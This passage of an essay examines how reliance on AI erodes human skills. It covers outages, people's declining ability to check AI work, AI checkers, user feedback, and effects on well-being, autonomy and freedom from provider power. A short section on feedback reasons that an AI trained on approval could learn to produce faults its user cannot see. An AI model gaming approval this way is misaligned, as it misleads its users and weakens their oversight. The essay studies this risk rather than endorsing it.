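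They also suggest that pilots could keep these skills by following closely what the automation does. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. But this is only a correlation, and the researchers doubt that people can keep paying attention to a system that almost never fails. Employers can instead make thinking through the problem a required part of the work. Singh and colleagues mention workplaces that have people commit to a judgment before they consult the AI, and the oil company Shell, which requires early-career employees to frame a problem before using AI.

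Making the AI more available may be cheaper than keeping people in practice. If one supplier is up 99% of the time, adding a second that is equally good and fails independently raises availability to 99.99% and cuts the benefit of reserve skill to a hundredth. The outages of September 3 are a reason to doubt that suppliers fail independently. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* leaves open whether the three companies share some dependency that outsiders can't see. A buyer should therefore ask whose data centres a second supplier uses before paying for it.

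A smaller model on a law firm's own computers would keep working when a distant data centre failed, though not in a power cut. If a client forbids AI on a confidential case, neither a second supplier nor a local model would help, and the firm needs lawyers who can still do the work themselves.

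## Whether people can check AI work they can no longer do

If the worker in the example has to catch the AI's mistakes and gets worse at it, their score with the AI will fall below 85 even if the AI is always available.

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in industrial plants where computers had taken over work that operators used to do by hand. Engineers had installed the computers to control the plants better than people could, but operators still had to judge whether the computers were working properly and step in when something went wrong. Bainbridge thought operators could at most judge whether the results looked acceptable, and that even this was "an impossible task" if a plant used a computer because human judgment wasn't good enough.

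Operators learn how a plant behaves by running it, and they forget when they stop. Many of the people watching the first automated plants had once run them by hand. Bainbridge reported a concern that these plants depended on skills later generations of operators would never acquire.

Applied to AI assistance, the argument has four premises:

1. The AI's work contains errors that matter.
2. Some of those errors will do harm unless a person catches them.
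3. Catching them takes the skill of doing the work.
4. Using AI weakens that skill, or stops people from acquiring it.

If all four are true, people's results with AI will get worse over time. Suppose the AI makes a serious error in 10 of every 100 jobs. At first the worker catches and corrects six of them, so 96 jobs turn out well. A year later the worker catches only four, and 94 turn out well. The loss is the AI's error rate multiplied by the fall in the share of errors caught, here 0.10 × 0.20, or two jobs in 100.

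Unlike the harm done during outages, this loss would appear in a test taken with the AI switched on. But the test would have to come after enough time for skill to fade, and include enough AI mistakes. If the AI made a serious error in one job in 200, the same decline in checking would let through one more serious error per 1,000 jobs, and a test of 100 jobs would contain no serious errors about 60% of the time. An examiner would need to choose unusually hard jobs or plant errors.

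### Learning to find errors

Much of the evidence that AI use can weaken the skill needed for checking comes from programming. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited 52 programmers who used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two short programs with Trio. Half of them, chosen at random, had a chat assistant running OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could write the full solution on request. All 52 then took a quiz without AI. They had to find errors, work out what a piece of code did and answer questions about concepts, but they did not have to write code, which Shen and Tamkin considered less important for supervising an AI.

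The programmers who had used AI averaged about 50% on the quiz and the others about 65%, a gap of 4.15 points out of 27. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that could be chance.

The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, though this is weaker evidence than the overall gap because Shen and Tamkin had not planned to compare types of question. Their plausible explanation is that the typical programmer without AI ran into three errors while writing the programs and had to fix them, compared with one error for the typical programmer with AI.

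They also watched recordings of the AI group and sorted people by how they had used the assistant.

| What people asked the AI to do | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Answer questions at first, then write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Find and fix errors, again and again | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Explain concepts only | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Write code and explain it | 3 | 24 | 68% |
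| Write code, then answer questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

The 12 people in the top half of the table averaged about 33%, and the 12 in the bottom half about 69%, slightly more than the programmers without AI. The lowest scores came from people who left the checking to the AI. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach. *When the Scaffold Stays On* also points out that Shen and Tamkin report no formal test of where the loss was concentrated. Still, the fraction experiments showed a similar difference between people who took answers and people who took hints.

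In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the engineer Sean Goedecke agrees that people learn less from a task when AI does it for them, but argues that they may make up for it by doing more tasks. Somebody who learns three-quarters as much from each task would break even by doing a third more of them. The AI group in this trial was not that much faster, which Goedecke attributes partly to people who retyped the AI's code by hand instead of pasting it. He also notes that GPT-4o was already an old model. A current coding agent would be quicker. But if programmers learn to find errors by running into them, an AI user would have to do three times as many tasks to get the same practice at the error rates in this trial. A better AI would probably leave them even fewer errors to learn from.

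The trial lasted about an hour and measured whether people failed to learn a skill, not whether they lost one they already had. Shen and Tamkin also didn't test whether the AI users would miss more errors in an AI's code while they could still use the AI. All 26 people with AI finished both programs, compared with 22 of the 26 without it.

People who supervise AI at work disagree about how much this matters. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. More than half said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work to Claude. Anthropic calls it a "paradox of supervision" that supervising Claude takes coding skills that relying on it may erode. One employee worried less about being unable to do the work alone than about being unable to use AI safely. A security engineer recalled a clever but dangerous proposal from Claude and thought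 it took experience to see the danger. One senior engineer, who had learned to program the hard way, mostly used AI where they already knew what a good answer looked like, which puts them in the same position as the operators who once ran their plants by hand.

Others were relaxed about it. One admitted to losing skills but expected to get them back if they were needed, and another doubted that programming would go back to the way it was. The employees gave these opinions about their employer's product to the employer itself, and not anonymously. Nobody measured whether they had become worse at checking the AI's work.

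### What people add to an AI's judgment

People who get worse at checking AI work can lose at most what their checking added. Suppose a worker checking the AI's work scores 85, and the AI's unchecked work would score 80. The checking adds 5 points, so a worker who no longer noticed any errors would still score 80. If the unchecked work would also score 85, losing the ability to check it would not lower the score.

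*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People with AI generally did better than people alone, but on average they did worse than the better of the two working alone. The combination beat both by about half a standard deviation when people were better than the AI at the task, but did worse than the AI alone by about the same amount when the AI was better.

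Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same design and equally accurate AI for both.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Added by the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% | +17 points |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | −4 points |

People raised the AI's score on the birds from 73% to 90%, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the 27 errors it made per 100 pictures, or 63%. With the hotel reviews, they introduced more errors than they corrected. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves or the AI. If so, a worker who loses skill will add less to the AI's work and may eventually make it worse.

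However, this compares two different tasks rather than skilled and unskilled people doing the same task, and birds may be easier to check for some other reason. Someone with little skill can also benefit a great deal from an AI while adding nothing to it. The people judging hotel reviews did 14 points better with the AI than alone, compared with 9 points for those identifying birds.

Even experts miss many errors. *EduPanel* (2026) describes an AI system that rates teaching videos. When its developers planted errors in the ratings, experts caught 44% of them and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct ratings. Suppose a reviewer with those rates overruled the AI at every objection, and always put an error right after catching it. The reviewer would improve the results only if

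(AI's error rate) × 0.44 > (1 − AI's error rate) × 0.10

which means that the AI would have to be wrong about 19% of the time or more. If it were wrong 5% of the time, then in every 100 ratings the reviewer would correct about two errors and introduce nine or ten. A sensible reviewer would treat an objection as a reason to look again, and would do better than that. But the more accurate an AI becomes, the better a person has to be to improve on it.

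So the argument is weaker for tasks that AI already does much better than its users, because their checking added little anyway. But an AI that is better on average can still make some mistakes that a person would easily catch, such as a drug dose ten times too high. A nurse who knows the usual dose adds something by watching for such mistakes and leaving the rest of the AI's work alone.

How much subject knowledge people need to check AI work depends on the error. *What Does It Take to Research with AI?* (2026) reviewed studies of the skills researchers need when they work with AI. The skill those studies reported most often was the ability to oversee the AI's output, which depends on knowing the subject. Without that knowledge, a researcher may accept a summary that sounds right but misrepresents the original study. The experts in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*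 (2026) knew their subjects but still seem to have overlooked faulty references in an AI's answers. The study suggests that they had little time and didn't know that AI systems often invent references. A librarian with no training in the subject could have found the problem by looking up the references.

Checking an AI's work is partly a separate skill, which people may gain by working with AI. A programmer who has used an assistant for a year may write worse code alone but know much better where the assistant tends to make mistakes.

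### Work that is easier to check than to do

Anyone who knows the rules of sudoku can check that a finished puzzle is correct, even if they couldn't have solved it. Anthropic's staff preferred to give Claude work like this, which takes much less effort to check than to do.

Mathematical proof is the clearest professional example. Lean is a computer language for writing proofs that a program can check step by step. Anthropic had a team of AI agents write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, and they took a little under two weeks. The proof runs to 13 million lines, according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*. Reading it nonstop at one line a second would take a person about 150 days, but nobody has to read it all because Lean has checked it.

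Even the people in charge of such a project may not need to understand the whole proof. *Machine-Checked Mathematics in the Age of AI* describes how the mathematician Peter Scholze still had small doubts about one of his own proofs. A team led by Johan Commelin checked it in Lean, and corrected and simplified it "without fully understanding it".

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes the statement at the top of the file, but not that this is the statement somebody wanted proved. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, calls the latter the one thing a proof assistant can't guarantee. For example, an AI could prove a claim about every number that is both even and odd. The proof would pass because no such numbers exist, but it would be useless.

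For Fermat's Last Theorem, a program confirmed that the statement matched the one in Mathlib, the main library of mathematics in Lean. The theorem is also simple enough to explain to a schoolchild. But for a new result about highly specialized objects, a reader may need years of training to tell whether the definitions are right. A mathematician who leaves all proofs to AI can manage with less skill at finding proofs, but still has to know exactly what a statement means.

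In most work, people can check some parts easily and others hardly at all. A shop owner who has AI build a website can test whether customers can pay, but won't see that the site stores their card numbers unsafely. People fix the errors that are easy to see first, so those that remain are more likely to need an expert.

The expert can be someone other than the user, however. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that a single review session with an expert can produce many test cases and reference answers, which a company can reuse. A hospital could have two pharmacists write 500 test questions for an AI that advises nurses, and rerun them whenever the AI changes. The nurses could then use the AI more safely without knowing any more pharmacology. But the tests would cover only problems that the pharmacists had thought of, and the hospital would have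 to keep some pharmacists who could write new tests.

Checking a sample also saves effort. Macnamara (2026) comments on a study in which eight AI models took less than an hour in total to extract hundreds of thousands of data points from thousands of research papers, a task that would have taken a person more than 6,500 hours. Accuracy ranged from high to low depending on the kind of data. A person could check a random 1% of the entries in about 65 hours and learn which kinds were unreliable. But the checker would still need to read research papers well enough to know the right answers, and most of the errors would remain uncorrected in the other 99%.

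### Having another AI do the checking

If an AI can do the work better than a person, another AI may be able to check it better too. Suppose 100 jobs contain ten errors, a second AI catches eight, and the worker looks for the remaining two. If the worker's catch rate falls from 60% to 40%, the worker misses an average of 0.4 more errors, compared with two more when checking without the second AI. The second AI therefore removes four-fifths of the harm done by the loss of skill.

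That calculation assumes that the worker is as likely to catch the errors the second AI missed as any others. The missed errors may be harder for people to catch too, and a worker who knows that an AI has already checked everything may stop looking.

A second AI is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the first. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains (extended preprint)* (2026) did not test having a language model check itself, on the grounds that the biases behind its errors would also affect its checking. Using a different model as the checker is more promising. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compared checkers of different strengths. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, a model of the same size from another family detected errors as well as a much stronger one. On open-ended trivia questions, a stronger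 checker did better, probably because it had learned facts that the first model hadn't.

When two AI systems disagree, at least one of them must be wrong. A user who has kept the skill can work out which, but one who hasn't can ask a third AI or choose the answer that sounds better.

Bainbridge pointed out that people can't watch closely for rare faults for more than about half an hour, so a plant needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm stops working. Somebody also has to notice when an AI checker stops working, but this takes far fewer skilled people than checking all the AI's work by hand. A company with 1,000 employees who use AI might need only a handful of specialists to test its checker, and the others could lose the skill with little harm to their results.

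The specialists' job may become more difficult. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) that the most advanced AI models are becoming harder to oversee.

### Feedback from people who can't judge the work

A user who can no longer see the problems in an AI's work can't tell the AI about them. In the earlier example, the AI makes ten serious errors in every 100 jobs, and the share the worker catches falls from 60% to 40%. Suppose the worker approves every job in which they find no error.

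| | Errors the worker catches | Jobs approved as delivered | Jobs that turn out well |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 6 | 94 | 96 |
| After a year | 4 | 96 | 94 |

Approval rises by two points even though the results get two points worse. A value learner that relied on approval would again treat the worker's loss of skill as better help.

The standard assistance game assumes that the human knows the reward function. People often know what they want but can't tell whether they have got it. A homeowner knows that a roof shouldn't leak, but may not be able to tell from the plans whether it will. Losing a skill can make a person's feedback less informative without changing their goals.

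If a less skilled user's mistakes are random, an AI can make up for them by collecting more feedback. Suppose the AI repeatedly offers a choice between two kinds of draft and adopts whichever kind the user picks more often. To adopt the better kind at least 95% of the time, it needs seven choices from a user who recognizes the better kind 80% of the time, and about 65 from a user who recognizes it 60% of the time.

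More feedback doesn't help if the user's mistakes consistently favor worse work. A user who can no longer follow an argument may prefer whichever draft reads more smoothly. If this leads the user to pick the better kind of draft only 40% of the time, the AI would be about 95% likely to adopt the worse kind after 65 choices. It could learn to produce work with the faults its user can't see, making the remaining errors harder to catch.

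This is an inference about what losing skill would do, but there is some evidence that an AI can misread even skilled people's reactions. The experts who checked *EduPanel* could also revise their own ratings of the videos after seeing the AI's. They revised 17% of them when the AI's rating was correct and 21% when it contained a planted error, so an AI that learned only from these revisions would have learned almost nothing about its mistakes. Asking the experts directly whether they agreed with the AI worked much better. They gave a planted error a lower agreement score than a correct rating 77% of the time.

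Feedback can also come from later results, such as whether the roof leaks, which don't depend on the user's judgment. But by the time a problem appears, it may be hard to tell whether the AI's advice caused it.

Planting errors in the AI's work offers a quicker correction. If the worker catches only 40% of them, four complaints in 100 jobs suggest about ten real errors, provided planted and real errors are about equally hard to spot. The developer would then know that the AI's work had not improved, but not which jobs contained the six missed errors. Bainbridge warned against making a system fail more often just to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. If the AI revealed each planted error right after the worker checked the job, it might avoid that problem, and it would show the worker how much their checking had slipped.

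## Skill as part of well-being and autonomy

A perfect AI would remove the harm done by outages and missed errors. Suppose the worker in the example has an assistant that is always available, never makes a mistake and never needs checking. With it, the worker scores 85 on every job until retirement. The score isn't higher because work can be free of mistakes without being brilliant. Their unaided skill still falls from 60 to 50, but they never have to work without the assistant. Are they any worse off for losing the 10 points?

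If an AI tool could never fail, someone who cares only about the quality of the work would have no reason to count the loss of unaided skill against it. Many people's reluctance to accept this is only weak evidence against it, because every tool we have used could break, and it is hard to set that aside when imagining one that can't. Someone who dislikes the thought of being unable to read a map may really be worrying about a flat battery. To show that the worker has still lost something, we need to say what it is.

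### Enjoyment, self-respect and finding one's way

Some skills seem to be no loss. The philosopher Elizabeth Fricker (2021), in *Should We Worry About Silicone Chip Technology De-Skilling Us?*, argues that many skills are only means to an end and that using them is drudgery. Fricker sees no reason, as far as well-being is concerned, to regret machines taking over this kind of work. Appiah mentions scrubbing laundry by hand, and a neuroscientist who uses AI for the boilerplate in grant proposals. The neuroscientist doesn't mind getting worse at writing boilerplate, because it isn't part of the science.

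Fricker thinks that people need some skills to live well, and in a 2019 chapter considered why we should learn skills ourselves when other people can supply the results. One reason is that each skill gives its own pleasure, which a person can get only by using it. Appiah recalls that in middle-class European homes of the 19th century, people who loved music usually played it, and heard symphonies in arrangements for four hands at one piano. With the gramophone, they could hear the whole orchestra, but they couldn't get the close feel for a piece that comes from practising it.

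Even a perfect assistant can't supply this pleasure, so the worker might really lose it. The argument holds even if the skill has no final value, since the skill is worth having for the pleasure. But it applies only to skills a person enjoys using. A worker who hated writing reports loses no pleasure when the AI writes them, while one who loved it loses the pleasure on the day they stop, when their unaided score is still 60. That worker could get most of the pleasure back by writing for fun, even after their score has fallen to 50.

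Fricker also argues that people need some skills to respect themselves, and need self-respect to be happy. Appiah retells a case from the sociologist Richard Sennett that seems to fit. In the 1970s, workers at a Boston bakery judged by eye and nose when the bread was ready, and took pride in it. By the 1990s, their successors tapped icons on a screen instead. The bread was still good, but the workers knew they weren't really bakers. One joked about having the skills for any trade, because the job required none.

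Workers at the old bakery had also burned their arms and strained their backs, and the new one employed a more varied group of people, though for lower pay. The case also doesn't show that these workers lacked self-respect, since they may have been skilled at things outside work.

Fricker thinks a few general skills are necessary for a happy life, whatever else a person does. They include keeping a mental map of one's surroundings and navigating them, which Fricker connects with being in control of one's life. In 2021, Fricker saw some reason to worry that computer technology was already weakening people's skills enough to reduce their well-being.

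Gillett and Heersmink (2019), in *How navigation systems transform epistemic virtues*, distinguish navigation, which can mean just following a set route, from wayfinding, which means understanding how the route fits into its surroundings well enough to find a new one. A satnav might take away wayfinding even if it gets its user to every address they type in. Someone who follows one to work for ten years may never learn that there is a park two streets from the office.

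Gillett and Heersmink cite research that links people's sense of knowing their way around with their general well-being and with feeling at home. People with strong wayfinding skills also explore and use more of their local area. But these are correlations, and low well-being may be the cause, since someone who is depressed may go out less and so learn less about the area. Many happy people also have a poor sense of direction, so it seems too strong to call the skill necessary for happiness.

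### Core human capacities

Ferdman (2025), in *AI deskilling is a structural problem*, separates skills such as basket-weaving and coding from core human capacities, which include reasoning, acting wisely, forming close relationships, creating, and persevering with something difficult. Ferdman is a perfectionist, which in philosophy means someone who thinks people live well by developing and using such capacities. On this view, losing coding skill may be harmless, and may even free time for other skills, but losing a core capacity is always concerning. Even a perfect assistant couldn't make up for that loss, because using the capacity is itself part of a good life.

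Most lost skills don't trouble Appiah much, but he makes a similar exception for "constitutive de-skilling", the erosion of abilities that make us human, such as judgment, imagination and empathy. People use these abilities every day, unlike reserve skills. Appiah expects their loss to appear as shallower conversation, or as a stock phrase where somebody would once have searched for the right word, rather than as spectacular mistakes. A test that compared the worker's 85 at the start with the 85 a year later would not detect this loss at all.

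Ferdman thinks it is unrealistic to expect people to prevent skill loss by willpower. People develop a capacity slowly, by practising it, making mistakes and learning from people who already value it. Someone who has developed it only a little may not see the value of developing it further. Ferdman calls an environment "capacity-hostile" if it offers few occasions to practise and discourages people from looking for more. A washing machine doesn't create such an environment, because it only removes drudgery. But Ferdman worries about the cumulative effect when AI takes over writing, searching, planning and deciding at once.

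If Ferdman is right, judging AI tools one at a time could miss the harm. Suppose a person plans 20 things in a typical week, including meals, meetings, a trip and a difficult conversation. An AI that takes over one of them leaves 19, which is plenty of practice, so an evaluator would find no harm. Each later tool could also do little damage by itself, but together the tools would leave the person planning nothing.

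Ferdman's main example is the AI personal assistant. One scheduling app, Sunsama, fits tasks into the user's day, reschedules them when something runs late, reminds the user to take breaks and suggests an evening journal entry. Ferdman accepts that people can use such help harmlessly, especially if it frees them to use their capacities elsewhere. The danger is that they get used to responding to prompts and merely follow plans they once would have made themselves.

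Some plans are also decisions about what kind of person to be. Ferdman cites Heyd and Miller, who think that people partly create who they are by planning their lives. An AI can be right about the quickest way to the airport, but whether to become a nurse or a carpenter may have no right answer until the person has decided what they care about. It isn't clear what it would mean for an assistant to never make mistakes about a choice like that.

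So far, there is much better evidence that AI can weaken particular skills than that it weakens broad capacities such as wisdom and friendship, whose loss would matter most. Ferdman describes some of the evidence about young people and smartphones as tentative. Cash and colleagues doubt that AI will erode basic cognitive abilities, but that doubt may not extend to these broader capacities, which probably depend more on practice.

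### Achievement

A climber who reaches the top of Mount Everest has done something that a passenger who lands there by helicopter has not, though both enjoy the same view. Ferdman uses this example to argue that the value lies in the climb. *Achievements, Luck and Value* (2010) defines an achievement as a success that results from a person's own ability. An archer doesn't achieve anything if one gust of wind blows the arrow off course and another blows it back, however good the archer's aim was. To exclude trivial successes, such as raising an arm, the definition also requires that the person either use a high level of skill or overcome a serious obstacle.

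To argue that achievements have final value, the paper compares two lives that feel exactly the same. In one, a person has a happy marriage and does well at work. In the other, the marriage rests on a lie that never comes out, and colleagues secretly cover for the person's failures. Most people would prefer the first life, and the reason can't be how it feels.

This comparison is less useful for judging AI because the person in the second life is deceived, while a worker who knows that the AI wrote the report is not. Many of us would object to the deception even if achievement meant nothing to us.

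If achievement has final value, the worker with the perfect assistant may be missing some of it, because the AI deserves most of the credit for the 85. But this was true even on the first day, when the worker could still have scored 60 alone. The value of achievement is therefore a reason against letting the AI do the work, whether or not skill fades afterward. The lost skill matters only if the worker later wants to do the job alone, and even then it may not reduce the achievement. According to the paper, someone with an injured arm can achieve something just by raising it. Similarly, a rusty worker who struggles through a report alone may overcome more than a practised one who finds it easy.

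Help from others doesn't rule out achievement either. Appiah points out that when Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's Last Theorem, he relied on results he had not rederived himself. A person who uses AI for routine steps may likewise achieve something they could not have achieved alone.

Even a real loss of achievement can be worth accepting. *Achievements, Luck and Value* compares achievement with beauty, saying that we should burn the only copy of a great painting if that is the only way to save a child, even though we would destroy something precious. A patient wants the doctor to find the adenoma and doesn't care whether finding it was an achievement. Appiah says that if working with AI saves lives, doctors who insisted on working alone out of pride would be irresponsible.

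### Whether it has to be this skill

People can enjoy gardening instead of arithmetic, respect themselves for being good parents and achieve something at chess. So the arguments from enjoyment, self-respect and achievement show that a person needs some skills, but not that they need any particular one. The worker with the perfect assistant could lose all 60 points, take up the cello and be better off. Fricker's core skills and Ferdman's core capacities are harder to replace, but they are so general that being able to write a report at 60 instead of 50 would rarely affect them much.

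This objection seems right about most skills and most people, but it is less convincing for somebody who has built a life around one skill. A 55-year-old translator who has spent thirty years learning to find the right word can't get the same satisfaction from playing the cello as a beginner, and may not have another thirty years to become good at it. The loss may be small for a translator who is 25, or who only ever translated for the money.

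The objection also assumes that people will have other things to be good at. That seems likely even if AI is better at everything. People still play chess, decades after computers overtook them, because the game is worth playing anyway. But such pursuits take free time, and the hours that AI saves may go to more work instead.

### Three senses of autonomy

Someone might agree that the worker could be just as happy with a different skill but still think the worker has become less autonomous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomy as governing oneself according to desires and considerations that are in some sense one's own. In arguments about AI, people use the word for at least three things: being able to act without help, being able to judge for oneself, and not being subject to anyone else's power. A person can have any two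 of these without the third.

| | Can act without help | Judges for themselves | Is not at another's mercy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with poor sight who can hire any of a dozen people to read to them | No | Yes | Yes |
| A good cook who believes everything one food writer says | Yes | No | Yes |
| A skilled miner in a town with only one employer | Yes | Yes | No |

Losing a skill makes a person less able to act without help, almost by definition. By itself, that can't be a serious objection to AI, because nobody can do much without help. Appiah uses the classic example of a pencil, which no single person knows how to make because making one takes the skills of foresters, miners, chemists and many others. Fricker also starts from the fact that everyone in a modern society depends on other people's skills.

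Depending on AI can increase what a person is able to do. In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) accept that becoming worse at coding alone may not be a problem for a programmer who now produces better code with AI than they ever did without it. They point out that people often give up some control over one task to gain more control over larger goals. Buijsman et al. worry much more about dependence on AI for decisions and values.

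### Judging for oneself

Gillett and Heersmink borrow Roberts and Wood's description of intellectual autonomy, or thinking for oneself, as "a wise dependence". An autonomous person draws on what others know but can keep their own view when somebody pressures them to agree.

A driver with a perfect satnav never needs to challenge its directions, but they still have to decide what they want from a route, such as speed, safety or a quiet road. A driver with no mental map of the area may never ask for the coast road because they don't know it exists. Losing the skill can therefore narrow a person's choices even if the tool does everything they ask. A better tool could prevent much of this. Gillett and Heersmink suggest that satnavs should point out features of the surroundings at important turns, and a satnav could also offer the coast road without being asked.

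Buijsman and colleagues study autonomy within one area of life, such as medicine or finance. They think it consists of enough competence to make informed judgments in that area and values that are really one's own. They cite financial professionals who reported that, as they relied more on AI, they knew less about their customers and about how to do their work unaided. They also describe students who gave each other good feedback with an AI tool but wrote shorter and vaguer comments once it was taken away.

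Part of their concern is that AI systems rarely show when they are likely to be wrong, so a person can't tell when to stop relying on them. A perfect assistant would remove this problem, but it could still change what people value. They describe an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people wrote about whether social media is good for society, with help from an AI that favoured one side. The participants' posts and the opinions they gave afterward leaned toward the AI's side. Only 10% of those who already agreed with the AI noticed its bias, compared with 30% of those who didn't. An assistant could have this effect even if it suggested only true points, as long as they all favoured one side.

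But the experiment doesn't show that losing a skill makes people easier to influence. It took one sitting, so the participants had no time to lose their ability to write or argue. People who regularly work out their own arguments might be better at resisting such influence, but that would need a separate test.

People may not notice that they have stopped judging for themselves. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026), which proposes rules for AI that behaves like a person, treats a decision as autonomous if it is the user's own. It warns that someone who has gradually handed their judgment to an AI may be entirely satisfied, so their satisfaction doesn't show that they are autonomous.

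Relying on help doesn't show that a person lacks autonomy. Someone who tells an accountant to do whatever seems best may have thought carefully about which decisions to hand over. Whether they could change their mind matters more. To do so, they need to understand the arrangement well enough to see when it no longer suits them, which usually takes far less skill than doing the accounts.

### Protecting only the skills that build autonomy

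If judging for oneself is what matters, we might protect the skills it depends on and let the others go. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling*, a paper for the 2026 meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology, proposes this. It sees nothing wrong with a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator, but something wrong with asking a language model whom to date, or with using one to write a first academic essay. It says people should avoid losing what it calls fundamental skills, which fall into three groups:

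- general capacities for making informed decisions over a lifetime
- the skills a community needs to govern itself democratically
- capacities that AI cannot simulate, such as moral thinking and decisions based on values

The proposal has the advantage of identifying particular skills, unlike the arguments from self-respect and achievement. It also explains why some skills can't be left to a few specialists. A ship needs only one good navigator, but a democracy can hardly govern itself if only a few citizens can follow an argument about taxes.

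It is not always clear which skills are fundamental. Someone comparing two mortgages needs to understand percentages to make an informed decision, so some arithmetic might count. But if a perfect assistant could explain in plain words what each mortgage would cost, the borrower might need only to understand the explanation. The skill needed for an informed decision therefore depends on the help available.

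Capacities that AI can't simulate are a doubtful category too. If AI couldn't do something, it would be less likely to take that work away from people. The category would also change each time AI improved. It seems better to ask whose decision something is. Even if an AI could perfectly predict whom a person would be happy with, that person might reasonably want to choose for themselves.

The paper gives four arguments for protecting fundamental skills: unhealthy dependence, the risk of an electromagnetic pulse, the value of autonomy, and the right to an open future. A pulse could destroy electronic equipment over a wide area, but this argument depends on tools failing, so it doesn't apply to the perfect assistant. The right to an open future means that adults shouldn't close off a child's options before the child is old enough to choose. This is a good reason to worry about never-skilling,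 because a child who never learned to write essays hasn't had the choice that an adult who learned and then let the skill fade has had.

### Power that a provider never uses

The company that runs an AI assistant may be able to withdraw it, triple the price or change how it answers. Republicanism, a tradition in political philosophy named after the Roman republic, holds that this power makes the worker who uses the assistant less free, even if the company never uses it and the assistant never fails.

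According to the philosopher Philip Pettit, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in the other's choices at will and with impunity. Hamilton (2025), in *Digital Domination*, illustrates this with a slave whose kind master never interferes. The slave can do as they like, but only because the master allows it, and will probably take care to keep the master happy. Hamilton argues that the companies behind social media and advertising algorithms have this kind of power over their users, because users have few ways to hold them to account.

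An algorithm, unlike the master, has no will of its own, so Sparks and Jayaram, two philosophers Hamilton discusses, conclude that it can't dominate anybody. But they accept that it can carry out the will of its makers, so the worker should be concerned about the company. This problem remains even if an assistant encourages people to reason for themselves. *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* responds to Matthieu Queloz, who argued that an adviser's personalized help and shared reasoning don't protect people enough from interference by bad actors.

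AI companies can and do change their terms. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Paid Subscribers May Hit Usage Limits Sooner* (2026) reported that OpenAI was testing a shared allowance for different ChatGPT features, which could make heavy users run out sooner. OpenAI also planned to reduce the limits for subscribers to its $200 plan. *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits* (McNeal, 2026) reported that users complained, and that on October 30 the company said it would double the limits for that plan and several others. OpenAI therefore had less power than Pettit's definition requires, because it could not ignore its customers without consequences, although they couldn't force it to change its mind.

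In *Why is it a bad thing to be dependent on LLMs?*, Carrigan is comfortable depending on glasses and Google Maps but not on AI. One of several reasons is that the company providing the AI could raise its prices or let the product get worse. Carrigan notes that such harms are anticipated as much as actual.

Philosophers who think of freedom as the absence of interference may see no loss of freedom in a power that nobody uses. They can still count the chance that somebody will use it, but as one more practical risk, weighed by its likelihood. Only someone who accepts the republican view will think that the perfect assistant's owner makes the worker less free even while treating them well.

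### How much protection a skill gives

A person who can manage without the AI can leave a provider that treats them badly, and losing the skill makes leaving harder. Suppose each point of the worker's score is worth $10 a month to them, and the AI costs $20 a month. At the start the AI adds 25 points, so the worker would pay up to $250 a month for it. A year later it adds 35 points, so they would pay up to $350. The provider may keep charging $20, but the most it could charge without losing the worker has risen by $100.

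That assumes the worker's only alternative is to work alone. The table shows the most they would pay if they could also switch to another AI.

| Best alternative to the AI | Unaided skill of 60 | Unaided skill of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | $250 | $350 |
| A rival AI that scores 80 and costs $20 | $70 | $70 |
| An equally good rival AI that costs $20 | $20 | $20 |

When a rival is available, losing the skill doesn't change the highest price the provider can charge. Even a slightly worse rival limits that price much more than the worker's own skill did. If the worker would pay $15 a month to avoid the nuisance of switching, the prices in the last two rows would rise by $15 but remain far below $250.

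Unaided skill may protect the worker even less than the first row suggests. If the employer accepts nothing below 80, a worker who can score 60 alone needs the AI as much as one who can score 50. Once most competitors use AI, being fairly good without it may not be enough to earn a living.

Taylor (2013), in *Market Freedom as Antipower*, argues that competition protects people from domination in general. In a competitive market, a seller who overcharges loses customers, and a customer who can easily leave isn't at any seller's mercy. Taylor quotes Adam Smith's observation that a tradesman with a hundred or a thousand customers is not absolutely dependent on any of them. This also explains why depending on others for pencils and bread seldom matters, because we depend on many people and hardly any of them could dictate terms to us.

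In Taylor's example of a sushi restaurant, a customer who lets the chef choose the meal gives the chef power over it, but the chef doesn't dominate the customer, because the customer could order from a set menu, go to another restaurant or eat at home. Letting an AI write a report can be similar. A worker with the skill to write it unaided has an alternative like eating at home, but the other alternatives may be enough to prevent domination without it.

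Competition protects AI users less well if only a few companies offer the best models. Taylor describes hospitals that agree on nurses' wages, so a nurse gains little by moving from one to another. AI companies could agree on prices in the same way. Switching is also harder for someone whose files, habits and office software are tied to one assistant. And users who can't judge an assistant's work may not notice when it gets worse, or know whether a rival's work is as good.

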